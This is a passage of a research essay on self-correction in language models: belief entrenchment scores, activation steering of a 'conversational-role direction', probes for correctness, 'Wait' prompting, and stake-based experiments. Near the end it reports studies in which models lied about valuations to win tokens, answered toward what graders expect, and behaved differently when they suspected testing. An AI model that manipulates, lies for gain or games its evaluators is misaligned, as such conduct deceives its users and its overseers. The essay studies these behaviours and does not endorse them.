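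The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, assessed opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a conference should accept it. GPT-4o read each reasoning trace and assigned a probability to the claim after every step. Its probabilities correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), who each judged about 20 problems.

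When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had positive scores. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Each score is a slope for a single reasoning step, and the effects can accumulate over several steps. If the same slope applied at each of ten steps and beliefs spread out evenly around 0.5, initial beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 would become about 0.36 and 0.64 in forecasting, and 0.23 and 0.77 on the Reddit opinions.

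Telling models to be critical of their own views made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 with no special instruction, a difference well within the margin of error. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, was clearly less entrenched than the others.

In forecasting, He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse. This suggests that entrenchment harms forecasts, although a weak forecaster might also be entrenched for some other reason. The paper-review results did not show the same link, perhaps because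 acceptance decisions are unreliable.

The score may not measure only the model's attachment to its beliefs, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly reflect how persuasive it found the text. Second, the three negative scores all came from paper reviews in which the model was instructed to argue only for its existing belief, an instruction that should have raised the score.

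### When reasoning should strengthen a belief

A positive score can also arise without any attachment, if the opening beliefs are too cautious. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.6 in some claims and 0.4 in others. After reasoning, it moves to 0.8 and 0.2. The slope is:

(0.2 − (−0.2)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4) = 2

If 80% of the claims in the first group are true and 20% of those in the second, the final beliefs are exactly right, and reasoning improves the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16. If the true shares are instead 60% and 40%, the opening beliefs were exactly right, and the same movement worsens the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.28. The Martingale Score is 2 in both cases. Much smaller movements would produce the slopes that He and colleagues found. For example, moving from 0.60 to 0.61 and from 0.40 to 0.39 gives a slope of 0.1.

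An ideal reasoner would not have started at 0.6 in the first case, so the score detects a real departure from the ideal. But the error is in the opening belief, and the revision corrects it. It is natural for a language model to behave this way, because it does much of its reasoning while writing its trace, whereas Bayes' rule assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. The model's first sentence may be tentative because it has not yet done the calculation.

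Whether the opening beliefs are too cautious probably depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. Good reasoning on hard questions should therefore pull extreme beliefs back towards the middle, which would give a negative slope. Forecasting was evidently hard for these models, since many did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The positive scores there, together with the poorer accuracy of the most entrenched combinations, are reasonable evidence of a bias. But He and colleagues also found that reasoning moved forecasts slightly closer to the truth on average, so some of the movement was justified. The Reddit opinions had the highest scores, but they have no answer key to show whether the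 models became too sure.

Errors in measuring belief have the opposite effect. If a model's belief stays at 0.5 but the judge records 0.6 at the start and 0.5 at the end, the belief seems to have fallen. If the judge records 0.4 at the start instead, the belief seems to have risen. Because apparent falls follow high readings and apparent rises follow low ones, these errors push the slope below zero. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that this can make a perfectly rational reasoner seem to overreact. The same error would have made the models in the earlier study look less entrenched than they were.

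After correcting for this error, Akke and colleagues found negative scores in five newer models, including GPT-5.4. The models chose batches of experiments, such as which protein variants or reaction conditions to test, and received the results before choosing again. They changed their beliefs too much in response to the results, especially after the first batch. Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. The models with positive scores received no new information while they reasoned, so the two studies can both be right. A model may grow more confident in a belief when it reasons only from its own text, and still give the belief up too easily when outside evidence arrives.

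The models in the biochemical experiments also kept choosing candidates close to those already listed in the conversation, even when they wrote in their traces that they intended to explore. When Akke and colleagues removed the earlier experiments from the prompt, the models explored more widely. The earlier results had kept them near familiar options, even though these were not conclusions the models had reason to defend.

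## Evidence from inside the model and from retraining

When a model corrects an error in the user's message but leaves the same error in its own turn, missing knowledge can't explain the difference. Researchers have looked for the cause by changing a model's internal state while it runs, retraining it, and measuring what its internal states contain.

### Changing who seems to be speaking

Tsui used activation steering, which means altering a model's internal state as it runs to see how the output changes. The state at one position and layer is a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Tsui gave the model each error twice, once in its own turn and once in the user's message, recorded the state at the error's last token, and averaged the difference over N errors:

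d = (1/N) Σ (state in model's turn − state in user's message)

The error is worded the same way in both states, so its wording should largely cancel out, and d should capture what changes with the speaker. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. In a made-up example with two numbers instead of 4,096, if the states averaged (5, 2) in the model's turn and (3, 3) in the user's message, d would be (2, −1). Subtracting d from (5, 2) gives (3, 3), the typical state for a user's error.

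Tsui then left errors in the model's turn, subtracted a multiple of d at layer 13, and let the model continue. d came from GSM8K-SC, the grade-school maths problems, but Tsui applied it to all three datasets. As controls, Tsui tried a random direction of the same length and, separately, added d instead of subtracting it. The table gives the percentage of errors corrected when the multiple was 3.

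| Model and dataset | No steering | Steered | Random | Reversed | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 89.5 |
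| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 57.6 |

Steering clearly beat the random direction in five of the six rows, closing between 15% and 71% of the gap between own and external errors. The exception was Qwen on the trivial SCLI5 questions, where the gap was small to begin with and the reversed direction worked just as well.

Steering in the random direction cut Llama's corrections on SCLI5 from 13.6% to zero, so steering of this strength can disrupt the model whatever the direction. The gain there is therefore better measured against no steering (35 points) than against the random direction (48.6 points).

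The strength needed is also puzzling. Subtracting d once should move the average state to that of a user's error, but this led Llama to correct only 3.4% of the GSM8K-SC errors. Other positions and layers probably still marked the text as the model's own, though subtracting a larger multiple may also work by taking the state outside its normal range. At a multiple of 5, Llama's corrections on SCLI5 fell back to 27.3%. It also sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own earlier output had become a user's message.

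Steering doesn't add arithmetic ability, so a lack of ability can't explain why the models had failed to correct the errors that they corrected when steered. But neither steering nor moving the error to the user's message shows whether a model never checks its own turn or favours what that turn contains.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text in the model's turn. Across the 14 models without reasoning traces, this reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors corrected rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the rate for errors in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised the share to about 60%.

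If "Wait" made the model treat its own text as the user's, it should move the model's state in the same direction as steering does. Tsui measured this movement at layer 13, on a scale where −1 is the distance from the average state for the model's own errors to the average for external errors. "Wait" moved the state by −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen, whereas steering usually needed −2 or −3 to have much effect. "Wait" therefore appears to work by a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models have learned from ordinary text that people reconsider after such words. "Wait" could still make the model treat its text as the user's at some other layer.

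"Wait" also keeps the model from ending its turn and lets it compute further. With "Wait", Qwen3-14B corrected 86.8% of errors in its own turn, slightly more than with a full reasoning trace. Testing a neutral phrase such as "In other words" would show whether any continuation is enough to prompt these corrections.

A firmly committed model should not change its answer because of one word that contains no argument, so this result favours the view that the model can correct itself but does not use that ability. A less committed model might still change its answer, since "Wait" suggests that something is wrong. Tsui did not test how the word affects correct answers.

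### Retraining on corrections

Tsui examined five ordinary fine-tuning datasets and found that even an example at the 95th percentile contained only one word that introduces a correction. If this scarcity causes the blind spot, training on examples of correction should reduce it.

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, training only a small set of added weights. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

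| Dataset | User's errors corrected, before → after | Own errors corrected, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

Most of the reduction in the blind spot on the first two datasets is real, but part of it is an artefact, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which narrows the gap. If its accuracy on those errors had stayed the same, the blind spots after training would have been 22% and 44% instead of 9% and 35%.

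More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, because Tsui's length limit had removed most of the mathematical ones. A small amount of training on such traces is very unlikely to have taught the model which letter follows A or how to solve grade-school problems. It is much more likely to have taught the model when to use knowledge it already had. The training also taught the model to write more before answering, which may explain why it corrected more of the user's errors on PRM800K-SC, the hardest dataset.

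None of this rules out the possibility that training made the model attached to its conclusions. Example answers that contain no retractions could teach a model not to check its earlier text, but they could also teach it to treat that text as settled. The new traces would counteract both lessons, because each correction is an example of both checking earlier text and giving it up. The small number of traces doesn't show which lesson the model had learned, since a learned preference might be as easy to remove as a learned habit. A more informative test would check whether the retrained model corrects convenient and inconvenient errors equally often.

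### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical reason why generating a token might suppress the detection of its error. They treat generation as a series of steps, each of which adds an adjustment f to the previous state h:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, earlier tokens)

An error disturbs the state, and the disturbance carries through each later step. The Jacobian matrix of a step describes how a small change before the step alters the state after it. Multiplying the Jacobians for all the steps gives a matrix F, which describes how the whole sequence changes a disturbance. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If F is applied repeatedly, the disturbance eventually grows when ρ is above 1 and dies away when ρ is below 1.

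The paper's central theorem states that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. In this account, the model's own error grows until its later states agree with the error, so the model has nothing to contrast it with. A user's error instead arrives as fixed text, which the model can compare with an undisturbed context. The theorem assumes that no step can magnify a disturbance without limit, that states follow the equation above, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue.

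The equation does not describe how transformers, the networks behind these models, work. A transformer adds adjustments from one layer to the next at the same position. It does not build each position's state by adjusting the previous position's final state. The contrast between own and external errors doesn't fit Self-Correction Bench either, because the experimenter inserted both kinds of error as fixed text. Also, a disturbance can fade without the model detecting an error. If the effect of writing "17 × 4 = 58" faded, the total would still be 398.

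According to a second theorem, a word such as "Wait" restores correction only if κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the state, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). However, the proof concludes that κ must be smaller than this threshold. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so any word should work in exactly the models that have a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the success of "Wait" by comparing its κ of 0.243 with a threshold of 0.026, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.95. At that value, their central theorem predicts no blind spot.

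Their tests add little support. They report a ρ of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. But the two pairs also differ in how many corrections their training data contained, which Tsui's experiment suggests is important. The four blind spots average 36%, yet the main results, supposedly from the same four models, start from 64.5%, which is Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. The 6.9% reported after adding "Wait" is exactly 64.5% reduced by 89.3%, the reduction Tsui found. The theory therefore gives no good reason to prefer one explanation of the blind spot to another.

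### Reading correctness from internal states

If a model's internal state differs between right and wrong answers, the model may have the information it needs to correct itself. Researchers test for this difference by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the internal state whether an answer is right.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes to study a model doing three-digit addition. They could read both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. A model might therefore carry information about the correct answer, 408, while writing 398. Their probes also predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. When they used probes to choose which steps of longer problems the model should redo, accuracy improved and few correct steps changed.

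In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the answers that reasoning models reach partway through a trace are correct. The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 on every dataset and above 0.9 at best. A similar probe did much worse on a non-reasoning model from the same family. Performance also depended partly on the subject. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school maths scored 0.82 on such problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, little better than guessing.

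Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident enough in an answer. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model uses its information about correctness inefficiently. But most of the waste came from rechecking right answers, so the result doesn't show why a model keeps wrong ones.

Some of this apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. In Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a very small model had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, although half did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" separated them almost as well, at 0.89, but was always above the threshold for answering yes. Moving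 that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

This is purely a problem of criterion, and no motive is needed to explain it, because the conclusions were not the model's own. The same bias was present before any training on human preferences, and a larger model in the same family did not have it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found that internal states added little to an error detector that already made good use of the output, raising its AUROC by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

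Larger models can still fail to express information in their internal states. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight models with up to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions whose evidence contradicted common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. At least 96.9% of the time, probes recovered the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' own answers were about 50 percentage points less accurate. The models may have favoured a familiar belief over the evidence, so the answer a model favours need not be one it has already given.

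### Whether the model can use the signal

A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use what the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may ignore the information, or that the probe may have detected only something correlated with it, such as how common a word is.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes experiments that inserted arithmetic errors into models' earlier turns. Probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were no better than chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong. When the researchers had the models redo the faulty step, the probes detected an error far less often, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without an inserted error, so many of the failures were probably due to a lack of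 ability.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a usable signal. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, getting 75.5% right, and then judged its own answers. It approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity was 1.67, and its criterion for calling an answer wrong was 1.34. With odds of about 3 to 1 that an answer was right, the ideal criterion would be roughly 0.67 (ln 3.1 ÷ 1.67) if needless flags and missed errors were equally harmful. Gemma's higher criterion would be ideal only if a needless flag did about three times as much harm as a missed error.

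Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma's activations at the line break just after its answer, before the model had processed the request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe distinguished those Gemma would flag from those it would approve, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from the model's outputs scored 0.715.

To test whether Gemma could use this signal, the researchers blanked out the answer's representation, which cut sensitivity from 1.17 to 0.09 in the sample used for this test. They then restored the original state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at the line break brought sensitivity back to 0.89, so the signal there can drive error detection. Restoring it at certain later positions had no effect, even though probes could read the signal equally well there. Removing only the state at the line break also had no effect, apparently because the answer's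 last token carries the same information.

Gemma's internal state therefore already represented the errors it approved as acceptable before it was asked about them. This is evidence against the idea that the model clearly detects those errors and approves them anyway. But the probe was trained to predict Gemma's verdicts rather than the truth, so it would pick up a biased evaluation as readily as an unbiased mistake.

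### What a motive would look like inside

To show motivated commitment, an experiment would have to find an internal state that makes the model favour a particular answer more than the evidence supports. A role signal shows only that the model treats its own turn differently, and a correctness signal shows only that it has information about the error.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies a different problem, when an AI agent should ask its user for clarification, but its method is useful here. One probe predicts whether a request is ambiguous, and another predicts whether the agent will ask. The second probe was almost perfect, but for one family of models a simple analysis of the prompt's text did nearly as well, scoring between 0.93 and 0.99. The study therefore gives weight only to signals that change the agent's behaviour when researchers alter them.

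For the shop manager's order, researchers could use one probe to detect whether the sum contains an error and another to predict whether the model will confirm the total. They would present the same incorrect total of $398 with a budget of $400, which the correct total of $408 exceeds, and with a budget of $500, which covers both totals. The sum would be in the model's turn both times, so a role signal couldn't explain a difference. If the model is biased toward keeping the order within budget, it should confirm $398 more often when the budget is $400. The error signal might be as strong as it is with the $500 budget but affect the verdict less, which would be a change of criterion. Or it might be weaker because the model checked less carefully, which would be a loss of sensitivity.

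The researchers would then copy the internal state that represents the budget from the 500-dollar conversation into the 400-dollar one. If the model then corrected the sum, the budget had been influencing its verdict. To check whether the number 400 was merely distracting the model, they could repeat the test with an irrelevant 400, such as the number of customers the shop has. They should also repeat it starting from the correct total of 408. In that case, only a motive to stay within budget should make the model more likely to report a mistake.

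Attachment to a first answer needs a different test. Researchers would look for a state inside the model that marks an answer as already given and raises the model's confidence in it. They would check whether this happens even when the prompt describes the model's earlier answers as unreliable, since that description should stop the model from counting its first answer as extra evidence.

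## Raising the stakes for being right

Probing and steering require access to a model's internals, but anyone who can prompt a model can tell it that more depends on the answer. The shop manager might add that she will lose a contract if the total is wrong, which gives the model an accuracy motive.

If the model confirmed 398 because nothing prompted it to check properly, the warning may prompt a proper check, and the model should then find that the boxes cost 408 dollars. If it can't find the error, the warning should make no difference. If it favours 398, the warning should help only when the model's motive to be accurate is stronger than its preference for 398.

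### When a higher stake changes the answer

The earlier example of a model that values consistency puts numbers on this. Call its reward for a right final answer s and its reward for keeping its first answer k, and let q again be the probability that the first answer is wrong. By the same calculation as before, the model should revise when:

q > ½ + k/(2s)

In that example, s was 0.5 and k was 0.4, so the threshold was 0.9 and the model kept eight of its ten wrong answers, those with a q between 0.6 and 0.85. Raising s to 0.55 lowers the threshold to 0.86, and the model still keeps all eight. Raising s to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.7, so the model corrects some of them. At an s of 2.5, the threshold is 0.58 and the model corrects all eight.

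The model with a poor detector and no attachment corrects two errors at every value of s, because it rates the other eight answers as probably right. If an experimenter raises the stakes only to 0.55, the two models behave identically. The same happens if the attachment grows with the stakes, perhaps because a more serious mistake is harder to admit. For example, if k is always 0.8 times s, the threshold stays at 0.9. So when higher stakes have no effect, the cause could be a missing ability or a strong attachment.

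If a model has no attachment to its conclusion, k is zero and the threshold is ½ whatever the stakes. Higher stakes give such a model a reason to check more carefully, which should raise its sensitivity, but no reason to revise more readily. An experiment on stakes therefore needs to include first answers that are right, to detect a model that merely revises more. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) shows that this is a real risk. It gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same first answers to yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, though least under the neutral one. The more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

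### Crossing stakes with detection

To interpret a null result, researchers need to know which errors the model can recognise. They could collect errors the model made naturally, mix them with right answers, and present each answer in a new conversation as a colleague's work, asking several times whether it is correct. Suppose the model reliably recognises 60 of 100 errors and misses the other 40. The researchers would then put each error back in the model's own turn and ask the model to check it, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that raises the stakes. The table shows how many of the recognised and missed errors the model should correct.

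| Explanation | Recognised errors, ordinary stakes | Recognised errors, high stakes | Missed errors, ordinary stakes | Missed errors, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Most | Most | Few | Few |
| Unused ability, stake triggers a check | Few | Most | Few | Few |
| Attachment weaker than the stake | Few | Most | Few | Few |
| Attachment stronger than the stake | Few | Few | Few | Few |

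The 60 errors that the model recognises elsewhere are the most informative cases. If it leaves most of them uncorrected even at high stakes, a general inability to find errors can't be the reason. The model may be strongly attached to its conclusion, but it's also possible that the stakes don't prompt it to check, or that it detects errors poorly in its own turn.

If high stakes do help with these errors, either the model could already find them but wasn't using that ability, or it was attached to its answers and the stakes outweighed the attachment. How often the model flags its right answers can help distinguish these explanations. Outweighing an attachment should mainly relax the model's criterion for flagging an answer, so it would flag more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Triggering a check that the model had been skipping should also raise its sensitivity, meaning its ability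 to tell wrong answers from right ones.

The 40 errors the model missed act as a control. If the model corrects many more of them at high stakes, the stakes may have helped it detect errors or made it rewrite more of its answers. Repeating the detection test at high stakes would show which happened.

No published study appears to have varied the stakes in self-correction while holding error detection fixed. The closest experiments vary the instructions instead. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered models off topic and counted how often they tried to recover. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 31.7%, but those attempts were about as likely as before to improve the response. A single correction rate would not distinguish more frequent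 attempts from more successful ones.

### A month's income for the right answer

Economists have long disagreed about whether people would overcome their biases if enough money were at stake. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford bonuses that were very large relative to local incomes. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then a different kind of question with a bonus for a correct answer. For 636 randomly chosen students, the bonus was 130 shillings (about $1.30). For the other 600, it was 13,000 shillings, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

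One question said that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and that the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10. Another described a disease that affects 1% of women, with a test that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the disease, but people who neglect the low base rate give much higher figures. A third asked which cards to turn over to test a rule. The base-rate and card questions each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

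| Task | Extra time with high bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Overall, students took about 40% longer with the high bonus, but only the improvement on the first row was statistically significant. In a fourth task, they estimated quantities after comparing them with an arbitrary number, and the high bonus did not reduce that number's influence on their estimates. The results are most conclusive for the abstract questions, where the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points, but gains of up to 14 or 18 points remain possible on the intuitive questions.

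The extra time the students spent shows that the stake mattered to them, so lack of effort can't explain most of their errors. Enke and colleagues think many students lacked "the right way of looking at the problem". Anyone who answers 10 shillings can find the mistake by adding 10 and 110. But more time on the disease question doesn't give students a method for combining the three percentages.

The students also had little idea that they were wrong. On the bat-and-ball type of question, their average confidence was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, but they got 39% right. Enke and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have limited the effect of the bonus, since people who feel sure of an answer see little point in more work. On that account, the students lacked the ability to detect their errors.

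Strong attachment is an unlikely explanation here because the researchers chose biases that do not depend on what people want to be true. People have no obvious reason to want the ball to cost 10 shillings, for example. A null result would be harder to interpret if a model were defending its own first answer.

### Paying people for answers their party may not like

Political questions give people a reason to prefer one answer. In 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president, Prior, Sood and Khanna (*You Cannot be Serious*, 2015) surveyed Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate. They called an error congenial if it made the respondent's party look better, as when a Republican understated unemployment. They measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones.

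Without an incentive, 39.6% of answers were errors congenial to the respondent's politics and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. Offering one or two dollars per correct answer cut this bias roughly in half, to 6.1 points, whereas in Nairobi an incentive worth a month's income did little to reduce most of the biases. The political result is consistent with a moderate directional motive in people who could have given a better answer.

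In 2008, Prior and colleagues also tried simply telling people that it was "really important" to answer accurately, which worked about as well as offering them two dollars.

| 2008 survey | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| Two dollars per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

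The appeal reduced bias by about two-thirds but hardly changed the share of correct answers. People mostly replaced errors that flattered their own party with errors that didn't. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed this effect, so a test on models should also record the direction of each error. The estimates are rough because each of these reductions of 6 to 7 points has a standard error of more than 3 points.

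Prior and colleagues came close to testing whether the effect of stakes depends on ability, because they also measured general political knowledge with unrelated questions. Incentives made no difference to people with little knowledge. They reduced bias among the more knowledgeable, which is what we would expect if these people could give a better answer but preferred a congenial one. However, people with little knowledge were less biased to begin with, so there was less bias for incentives to reduce.

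When the questions mentioned President Bush, which should strengthen the partisan motive, the effect of the incentives fell by about half. The threshold formula predicts this when k rises, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A person paid only for correct answers has no reason to admit ignorance and may guess in their party's favour. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) therefore also paid people for answering "don't know". Small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, which showed that people often recognise their own lack of knowledge.

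These experiments don't establish how people chose their answers when they weren't paid. They may have known the right answer and given another to support their party. Or they may have taken a shortcut, such as a Democrat assuming that unemployment must be high under a Republican president, and thought harder only when paid. Any gap between the parties that remains with payment is also ambiguous, because the payment may have been too small, the two sides may have learned different things from the news, or they may interpret the same facts differently even when they try to be accurate. Paid respondents may also give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct, and a model that expects to be graded may do the same.

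### A stake that exists only in the prompt

The Nairobi students received their money within a day, but a model promised a bonus receives nothing. For the model, the promise is more text that affects the next token. It could still have an effect if careful answers tend to follow such promises in the training data, or if training has given the model a preference that the promised outcome would satisfy.

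In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the second possibility. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models compared the entries without being told what was at stake.

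In 51.2% of decided comparisons, the judges preferred the entry written for an outcome the model ranked highly, which is no better than chance. But when the prompt urged the model to do well, they preferred its entry 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was statistically clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement. Consequences did have some effect, because the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no outcome.

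"Check this very carefully" and "a contract depends on this" may affect self-correction in different ways. The first is an instruction, which a model might follow without caring about the result. If it leads to a correction, the model most likely already had the ability to find the error but hadn't used it. The second raises the stakes only if the model cares about the contract, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that researchers can't assume a model cares even about outcomes it says it prefers. However, their tasks measured writing quality, and promising an outcome might affect whether a model catches an error differently.

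Promising models money has done little to improve their accuracy either. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable effect of offering payment for correct answers. On some tasks the models had no room to improve. They got every addition right without an offer, for example. They had plenty of room on sudoku (25.0% correct) and counting zeros in a grid (27.2%). But the experiment limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, and marked longer ones as wrong, so a model that responded to the offer by reasoning for longer could have lost marks.

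In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a hypothetical payment while four models divided points between two accounts, and scored the consistency of each model's choices from 0 to 1. Hypothetical payment made no substantial difference, and the choices of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, became less consistent as the stakes grew. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already scored at least 0.994, so higher stakes could hardly have raised their scores. A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong, so these scores are weak evidence about error correction.

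A model's self-reported motivation is a poor measure of whether a stake has affected it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money raised the small model Mistral 7B's reported motivation before a task from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. The length of the reasoning trace is a closer equivalent of the students' response times, though a longer trace doesn't necessarily contain a better check.

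### Praise for caution or for confidence

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) varied what a prompt praised rather than how much was at stake. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, solved the same kinds of arithmetic and calendar problems under a prompt that praised caution and one that praised confident, concise answers. At its high reasoning setting, it was correct in 19 of 24 runs (0.792) with praise for caution and 16 of 24 (0.667) with praise for confidence, a gap that could easily be due to chance. At the medium setting, its accuracy was 0.625 under both prompts.

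The kinds of error differed more. When the prompt praised caution, the model expressed doubt more often and gave four confident wrong answers, compared with eight when the prompt praised confidence. These numbers are small too, but they suggest a shift in how certain the model had to be before committing to an answer. Its hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer when the prompt praised caution, but accuracy did not improve at the medium setting.

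### Stakes built into the task

A stake may work better if it changes which action earns the most. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six settings where manipulation could benefit them. In one, two copies of a model split 100 tokens according to how much each claimed to value them, so exaggerating brought a larger share. The researchers then penalized false claims. When the penalty was large enough that lying never brought a net gain, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying.

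Incentives had much smaller average effects in four settings where the prompt only emphasised a goal the model already had. Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives have little effect unless they are part of the task's structure. The evidence for a general rule is weaker than this suggests, because the two kinds of incentive appeared in different tasks, and the researchers warn against comparing effect sizes across tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 did respond to the verbal incentive in one of the four settings, sorting email. The study also measured manipulation rather than accuracy.

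The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, lied about as often under the largest penalty as without one. Zaman and colleagues think it was not working out the penalty's consequences. Responding to stakes therefore requires the ability to work out their consequences, and a model may ignore them because it fails to do this.

These results suggest giving the model a scoring rule instead of a warning. The manager's prompt could offer 1 point for a right final total and deduct 1 for a wrong one in one condition, and use 100 points instead in the other. Before applying the rule to the model's own answers, researchers would check that the model can identify whether keeping or revising an answer earns more at a given probability of error. The best threshold for revising is ½ in both conditions, so if sensitivity stays the same but the model revises its own answers more readily when 100 points are at stake,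 something other than the score was probably keeping it from revising in the 1-point condition.

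## Models given a reason to prefer one answer

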